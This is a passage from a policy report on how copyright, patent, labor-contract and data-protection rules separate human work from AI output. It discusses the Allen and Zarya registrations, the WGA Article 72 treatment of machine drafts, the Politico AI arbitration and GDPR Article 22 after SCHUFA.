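4. Describe the remaining AI material briefly under "Material Excluded". The AI tool and its maker do not belong in the list of authors.
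5. If in doubt, state that the work contains AI-generated material and wait for the examiner to write back.

The threshold in the first step is low. The law firm Skadden's *Copyright Office Provides Guidance on the Registration of Works* (2023) explains that the applicant considers whether each AI-generated component, taken by itself, would be copyrightable if a person had made it. If it would not, the applicant need not mention it. The Supreme Court requires only a "modicum" of creativity, so a single machine-written page in a 90,000-word novel should be declared, however small its share of the book. Someone registering a film in which AI sharpened every frame may have nothing to declare, because the Office's examples of assistive use include sharpening, de-blurring and color correction, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

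The declaration can be very short. In the U.S. Copyright Office's webinar *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, staff promised applicants that they would never have to supply a spreadsheet of every use of AI. This makes honest disclosure easier but the public record less useful. Someone who wants to reuse one drawing from a picture book learns little from the entry "some artwork generated by artificial intelligence".

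The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains which human contributions count as authorship. After receiving more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on this subject, the Office concluded that existing law could settle the question case by case. Another law firm's summary, Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025), lists the kinds of contribution, and the table adds an example of each.

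| What the person did | Example | What copyright covers |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI as an aid | Removed an unwanted object from a photograph, or asked for plot ideas and wrote the story | The work, as if AI had played no part |
| Wrote prompts only | Asked for a poem about copyright in Shakespeare's style | Nothing in the poem, though a creative prompt may itself be protected |
| Supplied expressive material | Uploaded a drawing and had the system color it | The drawing, as far as people can still perceive it in the result |
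| Arranged AI material | Set generated pictures beside their own text | The text and the arrangement, but no single picture |
| Modified AI material | Repainted much of a generated landscape | The changes, if they are creative enough |

In most rows, the author's right grows with the human contribution, so nobody has to decide whether a mixed work as a whole is "human" or "AI". The exception is the row for prompts, which give the author no right however many there are. Scaling the right this way is an advantage over Amazon's two categories, where one early step decides how the entire book is classed.

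An artist who edits a picture in Photoshop remains its author, but the 2023 guidance applies the same analysis to edits made with Photoshop's AI features as to any other AI output, so calling a tool an editor does not exempt those edits.

### Four works, from no human author to 624 prompts

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which he described as created autonomously by a machine. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he named his system, the Creativity Machine, as sole author and himself as owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court relied partly on provisions that make no sense for a machine, such as a copyright term measured by the author's life and rights that pass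 to a widow or widower.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, calls the end of the road for Thaler, at least for now. The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. The ruling is of little help to people drafting boundaries between assisted and generated work, because Thaler conceded the point usually in dispute. Unlike most applicants, he also had a reason to emphasize the machine's part, since he wanted the law to recognize it.

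The artist Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures with Midjourney, an image generator, using what they described as "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The US Copyright Office registered the book, then learned how the pictures had been made and began proceedings to cancel the registration. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one covering the text and the selection and arrangement of pictures and words. The individual images were unprotected, although the Office accepted that Kashtanova's own edits to some of them could count as authorship. A rival could not copy the book's pages, but US copyright would probably not stop it from printing one of the unedited pictures on a T-shirt.

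*A Single Piece of American Cheese* contains no human drawing or text. Invoke, an image software company, started from a generated picture, then selected a region and had the system fill it with something new about 35 times, a technique called inpainting. The Office refused registration at first, but accepted the work in January 2025 after the company supplied a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material. It is an administrative decision that no court has tested. The video probably mattered a great deal, because the finished picture alone does not show whether a person assembled 35 parts or typed one sentence.

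Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, chose one result, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. His copyright application in September 2022 named him as sole author and did not mention AI, but press coverage of the prize had made his use of Midjourney widely known. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the examiner found that the retouching showed "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registration if Allen disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. Allen declined, the Office refused to register the work, and he sued.

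The case is still open. Allen asked the federal court in Colorado in August 2025 to rule without a trial, and the Copyright Office made the same request in January 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026, as the Office's request is the latest entry in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Law360's running list of coverage.

In these cases, registration did not depend on the amount of work involved. By the Copyright Office's reasoning, Allen's 624 prompts did not qualify his image for registration, though an hour of retouching might have. Invoke received a registration after making perhaps 35 choices, because it combined many pieces into a composition, while Allen picked a single finished image. Allen conceded in his filing that choosing one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

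A creator who learns this may generate parts and assemble them instead of prompting for a whole work. This mostly isn't definitional arbitrage, because the creator does contribute an arrangement and gets rights only in that arrangement. It would be arbitrage if the assembly were a formality, for example if someone generated a complete picture, cut it into 35 pieces and put them back where they were. The guidance requires the selection or arrangement to be "sufficiently creative", which should exclude this case if the examiner knows how the picture was made.

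### Whether prompting can amount to authorship

Allen's weakest argument is that he worked hard. In *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that effort alone does not entitle a work to copyright. The Office compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, turns down several attempts and accepts one. The painter is the author, though the collector may have worked hard on the instructions.

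His comparison with photography is better. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had produced it, and few people now think that pressing a button disqualifies a photographer. The Office replies that Wilde's photographer had posed him, chosen his costume and arranged the light. Allen described choosing a subject, tone, style and composition, which the Office regards as ideas that copyright does not protect. He did not claim to have specified how many figures appear or where the light falls.

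Allen also relies on the idea that an author can adopt an accident. A 1951 appeals court decision suggested that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the result as their own. The Office reads this as covering only accidents in the engraver's own work. On that reading, Allen cannot adopt a picture that somebody or something else made.

The best evidence for the Office's position comes from Midjourney. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers, and according to the company's instructions, a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a picture with a cake. The Office's own test for the 2025 report, described in the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* (2025), produced a picture of a cat with a human hand that the prompt had not requested. In *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, Gans criticizes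 the rule using a picture he generated of an official opening a can of worms. He admits that he did not know what the picture would look like, which tends to support the Office's position.

However, the test should be whether the person chose the details of the output, and repeating a prompt to see how much the results vary cannot establish that. The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledges in the 2025 report that a Midjourney user can fix the "seed", the number from which the system starts, and get nearly the same image each time. The output is then predictable, but the user has decided no more of its details than before.

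Courts already have a rule for whether a person who delegates the making of a work is its author. In *Andrien* (1991), a man who gave a printer detailed directions for combining a set of maps could be the author, because the printer only carried them out. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a woman who told programmers what a program should do was not an author, because they decided how to write it. The dispute over prompts is about whether an AI generator is more like the printer or the programmers.

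For the Midjourney of 2022, the programmers are clearly the better comparison, but the answer may be different for newer tools. The conclusion in the Office's report, as quoted in Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025), depends on "current generally available technology", and the Office notes in its court filing that the Allen case does not concern models released from early 2025 that let users edit a picture through plain instructions. Suppose an illustrator gives such a model fifty instructions, such as to move the lamp to the left, shorten the coat and turn the child toward the window, and the model makes exactly those changes and no others. It is hard to see why the illustrator has less claim than someone who made the same changes in Photoshop. The Office would probably answer that the model still decided how the shortened coat hangs. That is true, but it is a reason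 to exclude only the folds of the coat and still protect the placement of the lamp.

The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* notes that a law professor, Edward Lee, has filed a brief supporting Allen. Even if Allen wins, the picture may not be registered, because the Office argues that the court can order it only to reconsider the application.

Other commenters argued that protection would encourage people to create more, while some warned that large amounts of machine-made work would discourage human authors. The Office saw no need for new legislation. I think the incentive argument is weak for pictures that take seconds to make, because people already make them in enormous numbers without protection. It is stronger for someone who spends weeks directing a model, but the rule on arrangement and modification already gives that person some protection.

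### What an applicant gains by leaving the machine out

An examiner sees little beyond the finished work and the applicant's statement. In Allen's case, the Office learned about the AI from the news. It had granted hundreds of registrations for works containing AI material by January 2025 and thousands by January 2026. The Office handles about half a million applications a year, so even 5,000 such registrations would be only 1 percent of a single year's total. Some of the other works must contain no AI material or only trivial amounts, but probably not every applicant who should have declared AI material did so.

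A false statement on the registration form shifts the burden of proof to the person accused of infringement, though the law still leaves the machine's part of the work unprotected. Suppose the author of a picture book claims to have drawn illustrations that a model made. If a company prints one on a mug, the author can sue with a certificate that covers the picture, and the company has to prove that a machine made it. Many companies would pay a modest license fee instead.

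The law has two main remedies for incomplete or inaccurate copyright applications. The Copyright Office can cancel a registration if the applicant left out essential information. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a court can also disregard a registration, but only if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The court must ask the Office whether it would have refused.

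In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an inaccuracy in a copyright application can invalidate the registration only if the applicant knew of it or was willfully blind to it. An honest mistake of law excuses the applicant just as a mistake of fact does. An illustrator who sincerely believed that heavy prompting made them the author could therefore keep the registration. The Copyright Office's 2023 guidance makes that belief harder to claim, although an applicant who never read the guidance may still sincerely hold it.

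The refusal requirement is also open to argument. When a work is part human, accurate information would usually have led to a narrower certificate, as it did for *Zarya*, and an applicant could argue that narrowing a certificate is not refusing one. The Office would point out that it refused Allen because he would not limit his claim. The Office's position is more persuasive, because otherwise applicants could claim an entire work and risk only having the claim reduced to the part they authored.

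The Office cancelled the *Zarya* registration over undisclosed AI use, but Kashtanova had applied before the guidance existed and still ended up with a valid certificate. The Office's filing in the Allen case cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a court threw out a registration whose claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that another person created. That case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an undeclared machine-made image.

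The formula from the start of this report shows how much the penalty matters. R is zero because leaving a field blank costs nothing. Suppose the broader certificate is worth $20,000 in license fees. Knowingly making a false statement in an application carries a fine of up to $2,500. If that were the only penalty, concealment would pay as long as the chance of exposure was below 89 percent (20,000 divided by 22,500).

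The larger risk is in litigation. Owners generally cannot claim legal fees or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, for infringement that began before they registered. An owner who loses a certificate during a lawsuit and must register again may lose the right to claim either. If that brings the total penalty to $60,000, the threshold falls to 25 percent. The deterrent is therefore strongest for people who expect to sue and weak for those who only want a certificate to show licensees.

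Correcting the record early has milder consequences. An owner can file a supplementary registration that disclaims the AI material, and the original registration stays on the record with its date. Similar rules should include this feature, because it gives people who understated the AI's role a reason to come forward before someone else finds out.

### Patents, and the British rule

A copyright applicant can disclaim the pictures in a comic book and keep the text, but a patent claim, the numbered sentence that defines what an inventor owns, cannot be split this way. If no human invented what the claim describes, the whole claim fails. In 2022, in another case that Thaler brought, a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. It is harder to decide how much a person must contribute when a machine helps.

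In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office applied the test for joint inventors to inventions made with AI, requiring at least one person to contribute significantly to each claim. Designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be enough, as could a successful experiment on an AI system's output, but merely presenting a problem to the system was not. The agency withdrew that guidance in November 2025. It now uses the joint-inventor test only to decide whether people invented something together, and treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person must have conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention.

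Suppose a chemist asks a model for molecules that might block a protein, receives forty suggestions and finds in the laboratory that one works. Under the 2024 guidance, the chemist could point to the experiment as a significant contribution. The 2025 guidance treats the model as a tool and doesn't weigh the chemist's contribution against it. Although this looks more favorable to the chemist, it is unclear whether the chemist conceived the complete invention before seeing the structure the model proposed.

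The change removes a question that examiners were badly placed to answer, since they rarely see how an invention came about. It also gives applicants more reason to keep quiet about AI use. A chemist who candidly describes the model's role puts the whole claim at risk, while one who doesn't will probably face no questions unless the patent reaches court, where an opponent can demand the laboratory's records. Copyright mostly avoids this all-or-nothing risk because an author can claim only part of a work.

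The United Kingdom took a different approach in its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which protects computer-generated works, defined as works with no human author. Under section 9(3), the author of such a work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Protection lasts 50 years from the year the work was made, while a human author's copyright usually lasts for life plus 70 years.

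This greatly reduces the reward for understating the machine's part, because somebody owns the work either way and gains only a longer copyright term by claiming to have authored it. But it creates a dispute over whether the user who typed the prompt or the company that built the system made the "arrangements". In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation that included removing this protection. Repeal would end that dispute, but it would also give people who generate work in Britain the same reason Americans have to describe it as their own. Britain has no copyright register, so they would not have to make that claim formally unless someone challenged them.

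## Writing the boundary into a labor contract

A Hollywood studio normally owns the scripts it commissions, so the rules on authorship have little effect on a screenwriter's income. Pay depends mainly on a contract between the writers' union and the studios, which sets a minimum fee for each kind of job. Because a full script costs more than a revision, studios had a reason to generate a poor draft with AI in a few minutes, hire a writer to "rewrite" it, and pay the lower fee for what amounted to writing a whole script.

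The Writers Guild of America struck for almost five months in 2023, and AI was one of the main issues. According to VICE, the guild first proposed barring AI from writing or rewriting the material its members produce. The studios' bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology. The agreement reached that September lets studios use AI but removes most of the savings from a machine-written first draft.

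### How the 2023 agreement treats a machine draft

Article 72 of the agreement, as published by the Writers Guild of America (2023), describes generative AI as technology that "learns patterns from data and produces content, including written material". It gives ChatGPT, Llama, Midjourney and Dall-E as examples. The definition excludes "traditional AI", such as software for computer graphics and visual effects, and programs for operational and analytical work.

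That exclusion has a limited effect. Under the agreement neither kind of AI is a person, so neither can be a writer, and the text they produce is not "literary material", the contract's term for the writing it covers. A studio therefore gains little by calling its text generator traditional, though it might avoid the more detailed rules on disclosure, pay and credit, which mention only generative AI. Few studios would want plots assembled from fixed templates, but a program that produced them could fall outside those rules.

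The detailed rules apply when a company gives a writer unpublished machine-generated text and tells the writer to base a script on it. The company has to disclose that a machine produced the text. The text does not count as "assigned material", which would lower the writer's fee, or as "source material", which would affect the writing credit. It also cannot disqualify the writer from "separated rights", a group of rights, including payments for sequels, that the agreement reserves for writers of original work.

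The table shows how this works for a film. The last row is an interpretation of the text, since the agreement gives no example of that case.

| Where the existing draft or story came from | What the next writer must get at least |
|---|---|
| Another guild writer, without AI | The minimum for a rewrite |
| Another guild writer, using AI with the studio's consent | The minimum for a rewrite |
| The studio's own AI, unpublished | The minimum for a full screenplay, plus an extra sum for working without assigned material |
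| A machine-written novel that somebody else published | Probably the minimum for a screenplay, without the extra sum |

The first two rows are the same because a script that a writer prepares with AI, with the company's consent, counts as the writer's literary material no matter how much of it the AI writes. Amazon's rule for self-published books instead treats an AI-written chapter as AI-generated however much the author reworks it. The difference makes sense because Amazon wants to know where the text came from, while the guild wants a writer to receive the full fee, which a writer who uses AI still does.

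### What the clause is worth on one script

In one of the agreement's examples, a company gives a writer a machine-written story and asks for a teleplay (a television script) based on it. The company must pay the minimum for a story and a teleplay together, even though it supplied the story.

For an hour-long network program in prime time, that combined minimum was $46,759 in the last year of the old agreement, according to the Writers Guild of America's summary of the 2026 agreement that replaced it. This minimum, like most others, then rose by 1.5 percent, to about $47,460. The guild bases its figures for streaming residuals, the payments writers receive when a program stays in use, on $21,058 for an hour-long teleplay and $30,398 for a story and teleplay, so the teleplay alone earns 69 percent of the combined amount. If network fees divide in roughly the same proportion, a studio that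 could count the machine's story as assigned material would pay about $32,900 and save $14,600.

The writer could lose more than that. The guild's health plan covers writers who earn at least a set amount in a year, and that amount is the same hour-long network minimum. A writer who sold one such script at the full fee would just qualify, and one who received only the teleplay fee would not. (From July 2027 the threshold rises to 110 percent of the minimum, so a single script will no longer be enough.)

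Without Article 72, a studio making a high-budget film would owe only the ordinary rewrite minimum, which is below $57,500. Under the article, it owes the full screenplay minimum plus the extra sum, so using a machine draft saves it nothing at the minimum rate.

A studio may still save money by starting from a machine draft when it hires a writer who earns more than the guild minimum. Established screenwriters often earn several times that minimum for an original script. The studio could offer such a writer less, arguing that the plot already exists, and comply with Article 72 as long as the offer stayed above the minimum. The clause therefore best protects writers paid near the minimum.

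### Where the clause could leak

Article 72 covers only machine text that has not been "previously published or exploited". Some such limit seems reasonable, since a studio that buys the rights to a novel can't easily find out how the novelist wrote it. But a studio could get around the rule by putting a machine-written story online for a week and then handing it to a writer as a published work. To prevent this, the companies promise in the agreement not to publish or exploit such material "for the purposes of evading this provision".

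The promise deals with crude evasion, but a studio's publishing arm could release 200 machine-written novellas and the studio could then adapt the one that sells best. The studio would say it published them to earn money and learn what readers like, which would be at least partly true, and the guild would have to prove it had another purpose. The promise also binds only the companies. If a stranger generates a novel, publishes it and sells the film rights, no company has evaded anything, but the screenwriter still starts with a machine-generated plot and may lose credit because of it.

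Drafts by people who are not writers are another weak point. A development executive might prompt a model and then rewrite a third of the result. The clause that treats AI-assisted text as literary material applies to writers, and the agreement sets no minimum share of human work for an executive's draft to stop counting as machine text. A studio could argue that the executive wrote it, but the guild could reply that the executive then did a writer's job and that the studio should have paid and credited somebody for it.

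A studio might hide the machine's part in the story, and the penalty for this is small. When a company pays a television writer late, the agreement adds interest of 1.5 percent a month, so a studio found out a year later would owe the $14,600 plus about $2,600. In the formula from the start of this report, with no rearrangement cost, hiding the machine's part pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 85 percent. An arbitrator might award more, and agents would presumably examine that studio's drafts very closely afterwards. The guild relies partly on its members to notice. The Writers Guild of America's *Know Your Rights* tells writers to contact the union if a company gives them AI-generated material or asks them to use AI.

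A writer's own use of AI requires consent from both sides. The writer needs the company's permission, which the company can refuse, for example because copyright may not protect AI-generated text. The company cannot make the use of text-generating AI a condition of employment, though it may require writers to use a tool that only checks for plagiarism. A studio can still pressure writers to use AI without formally requiring it, for example by asking for a full screenplay in two weeks.

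When a writer uses AI under such a deadline, the original problem can return with the next writer. The first writer collects the full screenplay fee for a weak script. The studio then hires a second writer to repair it and owes that writer only the rewrite minimum, because the script now counts as a person's work.

### What the 2026 agreement added

The next agreement, which members ratified on 24 April, runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) changes only the paragraph on meetings in Article 72. It leaves the definition of generative AI, the treatment of machine drafts and the promise about publishing unchanged.

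Under the new text, a studio that licenses scripts for training AI must notify the guild in writing and, if the guild requests it, meet to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any". *Know Your Rights* blurs this a little by describing written notice "including any remuneration for writers". The memorandum makes remuneration a subject for the meeting and does not require the studio to pay writers anything.

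The duty to notify also applies only if the licensee is a third party not affiliated with the studio, the license provides for compensation to the studio, and the AI system is "public-facing," commercially available and meant to create new outputs. A studio that gives its scripts to a sister company's laboratory owes no notice under this paragraph, and neither does one that has a private system trained for its own story department. A studio that swaps its library for free use of a model could argue that it received no compensation, though a free service worth millions looks a lot like compensation. The twice-yearly meetings from the 2023 agreement remain, and the guild can raise the studios' private uses there.

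One change that does not mention AI also affects machine drafts. A writer with a teleplay credit on a program where no other writer has a story credit now gets the full fixed residual, as if the writer held both credits. By the guild's figures, this raises such residuals by 44 to 54 percent. Since a machine cannot receive a story credit, a studio that somehow got a machine-written story past Article 72 would no longer also save on residuals.

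The other change is a new minimum for a "page-one rewrite", in which the company directs a writer to replace all or substantially all of a screenplay. The minimum is $57,500 for a high-budget film and $31,500 for a low-budget one, rising in later years. It would help a second writer who has to replace a poor AI-assisted script, but a footnote limits it to jobs that the contract itself labels a page-one rewrite. A studio can therefore order a complete replacement, call it a rewrite, and owe only the ordinary minimum, so the new fee will mostly help writers whose agents insist on the label. A studio can't avoid Article 72 by relabeling the job, because that article depends on how the draft was produced, though the studio can hide this.

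### Politico's tools from outside the newsroom

Journalists have fixed salaries, so a machine draft does not change the fee for a story. Their unions have bargained mainly over notice, layoffs and who checks the output. The contract at the news organization Politico, published by the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024), covers all three and led to one of the first US arbitration rulings on AI in journalism.

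Under the contract, Politico may adopt new AI technology. If the technology will "materially and substantively impact" the duties of union members, the company must give 60 days' notice and, if the union wants, bargain in good faith about the effects. If the two sides do not agree by the end of that period, the company may put its final proposal into practice. A separate sentence requires that any AI use by Politico or its employees to "supplement or assist in their newsgathering" comply with Politico's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

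In August 2024 the union filed grievances over two products that Politico had introduced without notice. Live Summaries produced running accounts of political events on Politico's site, including that year's Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Capitol AI Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate policy reports of about 500 words from Politico's archive.

Politico argued in its defense that tools from the technical and business side of the company fell outside the journalists' contract, according to Boston DSA's *AI in Court*, a commentary sympathetic to the union. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, cites Nieman Lab's report that the deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, said at the hearing that the Report-Builder sat "outside the newsroom". He explained that product and engineering staff had built it and that editorial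 staff did not review its output. MediaPost quotes him as saying he would not publish one faulty report as an article "because it's not an article".

This comes close to pure definitional arbitrage. The reports had headlines, cited journalists' bylined work, and went to subscribers under Politico's brand. The company argued that the oversight rule did not apply to them, partly because nobody in the newsroom oversaw them. By that reasoning, any product made without oversight would be exempt from the rule requiring it. The contract's wording also counted against management, because the sentence on newsgathering applies to use "by POLITICO or its employees" and is not limited to one department.

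Management had a better argument under the notice clause. A report generator for subscribers does not obviously change what any reporter does on a given day, so it may not have had a material impact on their duties. The union could reply that reporters' job is to write policy reports for subscribers.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. Most public information about the decision comes from the union's side. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that the arbitrator found Politico gave no notice or chance to bargain in either case, ran the summaries at the top of the homepage without human editing, and left their errors uncorrected. The reports also went out without editorial review, despite "glaring errors". Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* adds that the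 arbitrator called some of the material "erroneous and even absurd".

Months of talks about a remedy followed the ruling. In May 2026, NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced that the company would close the Report-Builder and not bring back the summaries. Politico agreed to the closure in negotiation, so it does not establish that an arbitrator would order a company to withdraw an AI product.

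Politico probably lost more by avoiding the clause than it would have by following it. If it had written to the union in June 2024 and bargained for 60 days, it could have launched the summaries at the convention in August on its own terms, as long as an editor checked them. The clause gives the union only notice and a right to talk, but it proved strong because the company ignored it.

The boundary may move again. Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools* describes a trial in which some subscribers can use Politico's energy reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Nothing suggests the arbitration prompted the trial. But a subscriber could ask one of these assistants for a policy report based on Politico's articles and get something much like the Report-Builder's output, but written by another company's model. It is hard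 to see who could provide human oversight in that case.

### Automated cranes and synthetic performers

The labor contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts draws the boundary by degree of automation. The six-year contract that their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified in February 2025 keeps the previous contract's ban on fully automated equipment, meaning equipment that works without human interaction, but allows semi-automated equipment with job protections.

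Under that definition, one person's involvement can make a machine semi-automated rather than fully automated. A yard crane that stacks containers by itself, and needs a remote operator only to lower them onto trucks, is semi-automated. It stays semi-automated if the operator looks after several cranes at once, even though most of the crane drivers' jobs are then gone. A ban on full automation therefore protects few jobs unless the contract also sets how many people work with each machine. The union was also concerned about smaller installations, and in June 2024 it called off contract talks over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks without its members.

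Under the 2026 agreement of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, a synthetic performer (an AI-generated character that is not a copy of a particular actor) must bring "significant additional value". This standard is harder to game with a technical change than a count of operators, because a producer has to justify the result, but it is easier to argue about. A producer could point to a creature no human could play, or to a smaller budget, and if savings count as value, the test would exclude almost nothing. A contract that borrows the phrase should state whether savings count, what the comparison is, and who decides when the two sides disagree.

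### Choices for a negotiator

NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* reports that more than two dozen of its contracts now have AI language. It recommends that negotiators protect union members' work, clearly define the scope of AI, and require members to oversee the output. The contracts above suggest that defining the scope is the least reliable of these protections. The AI article in Politico's contract applies to "new AI technology" but does not define it, so it is unclear whether the article covers a text generator added in a routine update to software the newsroom already uses. The screenwriters defined AI, but their pay protection depends much more on the rule that machine text counts for nothing.

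A clause about output is simpler to apply. According to Nieman Lab, the 2024 contract at the publisher Ziff Davis places no specific limits on how editorial staff use generative AI, but it requires "human beings with editing responsibilities" to direct and review AI content. This is more exact than Politico's "human oversight", which does not specify whose. A product manager who looks over a sample of reports each month might satisfy Politico's wording but would have trouble satisfying Ziff Davis's. Neither clause specifies how careful the review must be, so a hurried editor could meet both.

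Clauses about the effect on workers come closest to what unions care about, but they require someone to establish why a job was lost. At Politico, an employee who loses a job "as a result of the introduction of new AI technology" gets ten extra weeks of severance pay and longer health coverage. If the company cuts twenty people who earn $1,500 a week, it owes $300,000 in extra severance if it attributes the cuts to AI and nothing extra if it attributes them to weak advertising. Both explanations may be partly true, and the company has the records. The screenwriters' clause avoids this difficulty by attaching the full fee to the job, so nobody has to prove what AI caused.

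This approach works only where a contract prices each piece of work. A union of salaried employees could get something similar by fixing numbers, such as the staff required per shift or per crane, that an employer has to meet whatever its reasons for buying the machine.

Negotiators also have to choose between notice and consent. Consent is much stronger, but employers rarely give a union a veto over technology. The screenwriters have a limited form of consent. Each writer can refuse to use a text generator but cannot stop the studio from using one. Notice is easier to obtain, but its value depends on what happens if the employer skips it. A union that settles for notice should try to specify the remedy in advance, for example that the product stays offline until the 60 days have passed. The AI article in Politico's contract specified no remedy, and the parties spent about five months negotiating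 one after the ruling.

Most union contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitrators know the trade, and US courts rarely overturn their decisions. Arbitration is usually faster than a lawsuit, but at Politico 15 months passed between the first grievance and the ruling, under a 36-month contract. The journalists could not strike in the meantime because the contract forbids it. An arbitrator's decision does not bind other employers. Journalists without a union have no such procedure, and as of 2022 only about one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union, according to a Pew survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review.

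The contract has to make clear which promises an arbitrator can enforce. The screenwriters' 2026 agreement requires studios to tell producers in writing that only certain named people may request a rewrite, but it excludes that paragraph from arbitration, so compliance is largely voluntary. The parties left the main question about AI training to the law. Under Article 72, writers who hold reserved rights can still argue that training a model on their scripts falls within those rights.

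The last difficulty is the length of the contract. A manager at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom whose journalists had authorized a five-day strike in a contract dispute, told the Columbia Journalism Review that it was "just too soon" to know where the tools would end up, and that commitments in a multiyear contract were therefore unwise. This worry is fair for clauses that describe technology. The screenwriters' definition will keep naming four 2023 products until 2030, though the surrounding wording is general enough that this should not matter much. The worry is less convincing for clauses about money, since a promise to pay the full screenplay fee does not become outdated when the model improves.

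Employers can also write protections that end before the contract does. Politico's ban on AI layoffs covered only the first 15 months of the contract and ended at the end of April 2025. For the rest of the term, until 31 January 2027, the company only has to "seek to accomplish" AI-related cuts by not replacing people who leave. A union that expects the tools to improve quickly would want its strongest protection in the later years, when the tools are more likely to be able to do its members' work.

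## Deciding whether a person or a system made the decision

Many rules on AI in hiring, credit, housing and health care apply only when a system, rather than a person, has made a decision or done much to shape it. Wang and colleagues note that the tools in these fields all help someone decide about a person and so raise similar concerns about fairness and accountability, which gives lawmakers a reason to cover them together. But a person nearly always takes some part in the decision, so the drafter has to settle how much that person must do before the decision counts as theirs. A firm that prefers to stay outside the rule then has to provide that much human involvement, or something that resembles it.

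Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs. An outside vendor's software scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter opens the 100 highest-scoring applications, interviews 40 people and hires 20. Nobody opens the other 900. At least six legal wordings could apply to this tool, depending on where and when the retailer operates.

| Rule | Wording that brings a tool in | Status in early December 2026 |
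|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Decision "based solely on automated processing" | In force since 2018 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Output used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | In force; the city has enforced it since July 2023 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | AI output is a "substantial factor" | Repealed in May 2026 before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Output serves to "materially influence" the decision | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
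| California's privacy regulations | Technology used to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decisions | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 6 | Listed use, such as recruitment, unless an exception applies | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |

The Colorado date is the least certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

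### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Firms may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so the retailer's 900 unread applicants have a strong claim.

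The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance that European data protection authorities finalized in 2018, a firm cannot avoid this restriction by having somebody click on each rejection, though the word "solely" seems to allow it. The reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The gap was wider when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a score for a person who was then refused a loan. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA disclosed the score and its general method but kept the weighting secret, arguing that it only provided information and that others made the decisions. The lender could have said that it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, which would have left the applicant without an explanation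 from either company.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had indicated that lenders almost always refused applicants with insufficient scores. The Court of Justice cited the risk of circumvention, because a rule that covered only the lender's final step would have left a gap in applicants' protection.

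After SCHUFA, adding a loan officer makes no difference if the officer follows the score. However, the judgment does not settle how heavily a lender must rely on the score for the rule to apply. The Court did not have to rule on a lender that refuses 60 percent of people with low scores and can explain why it accepted the others. The credit agency's legal position also depends on conduct it cannot see, since each lender chooses how to use the score. The agency could ask its customers to promise not to rely heavily on scores, which would give it a formal defense while loan officers carried on as before.

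The Court's reasoning could extend to the vendor of the retailer's software. In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs similarly want to hold a hiring-software company liable for rejections. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier to justify under the contract exception, but kept the word "solely".

### New York's rule about weight

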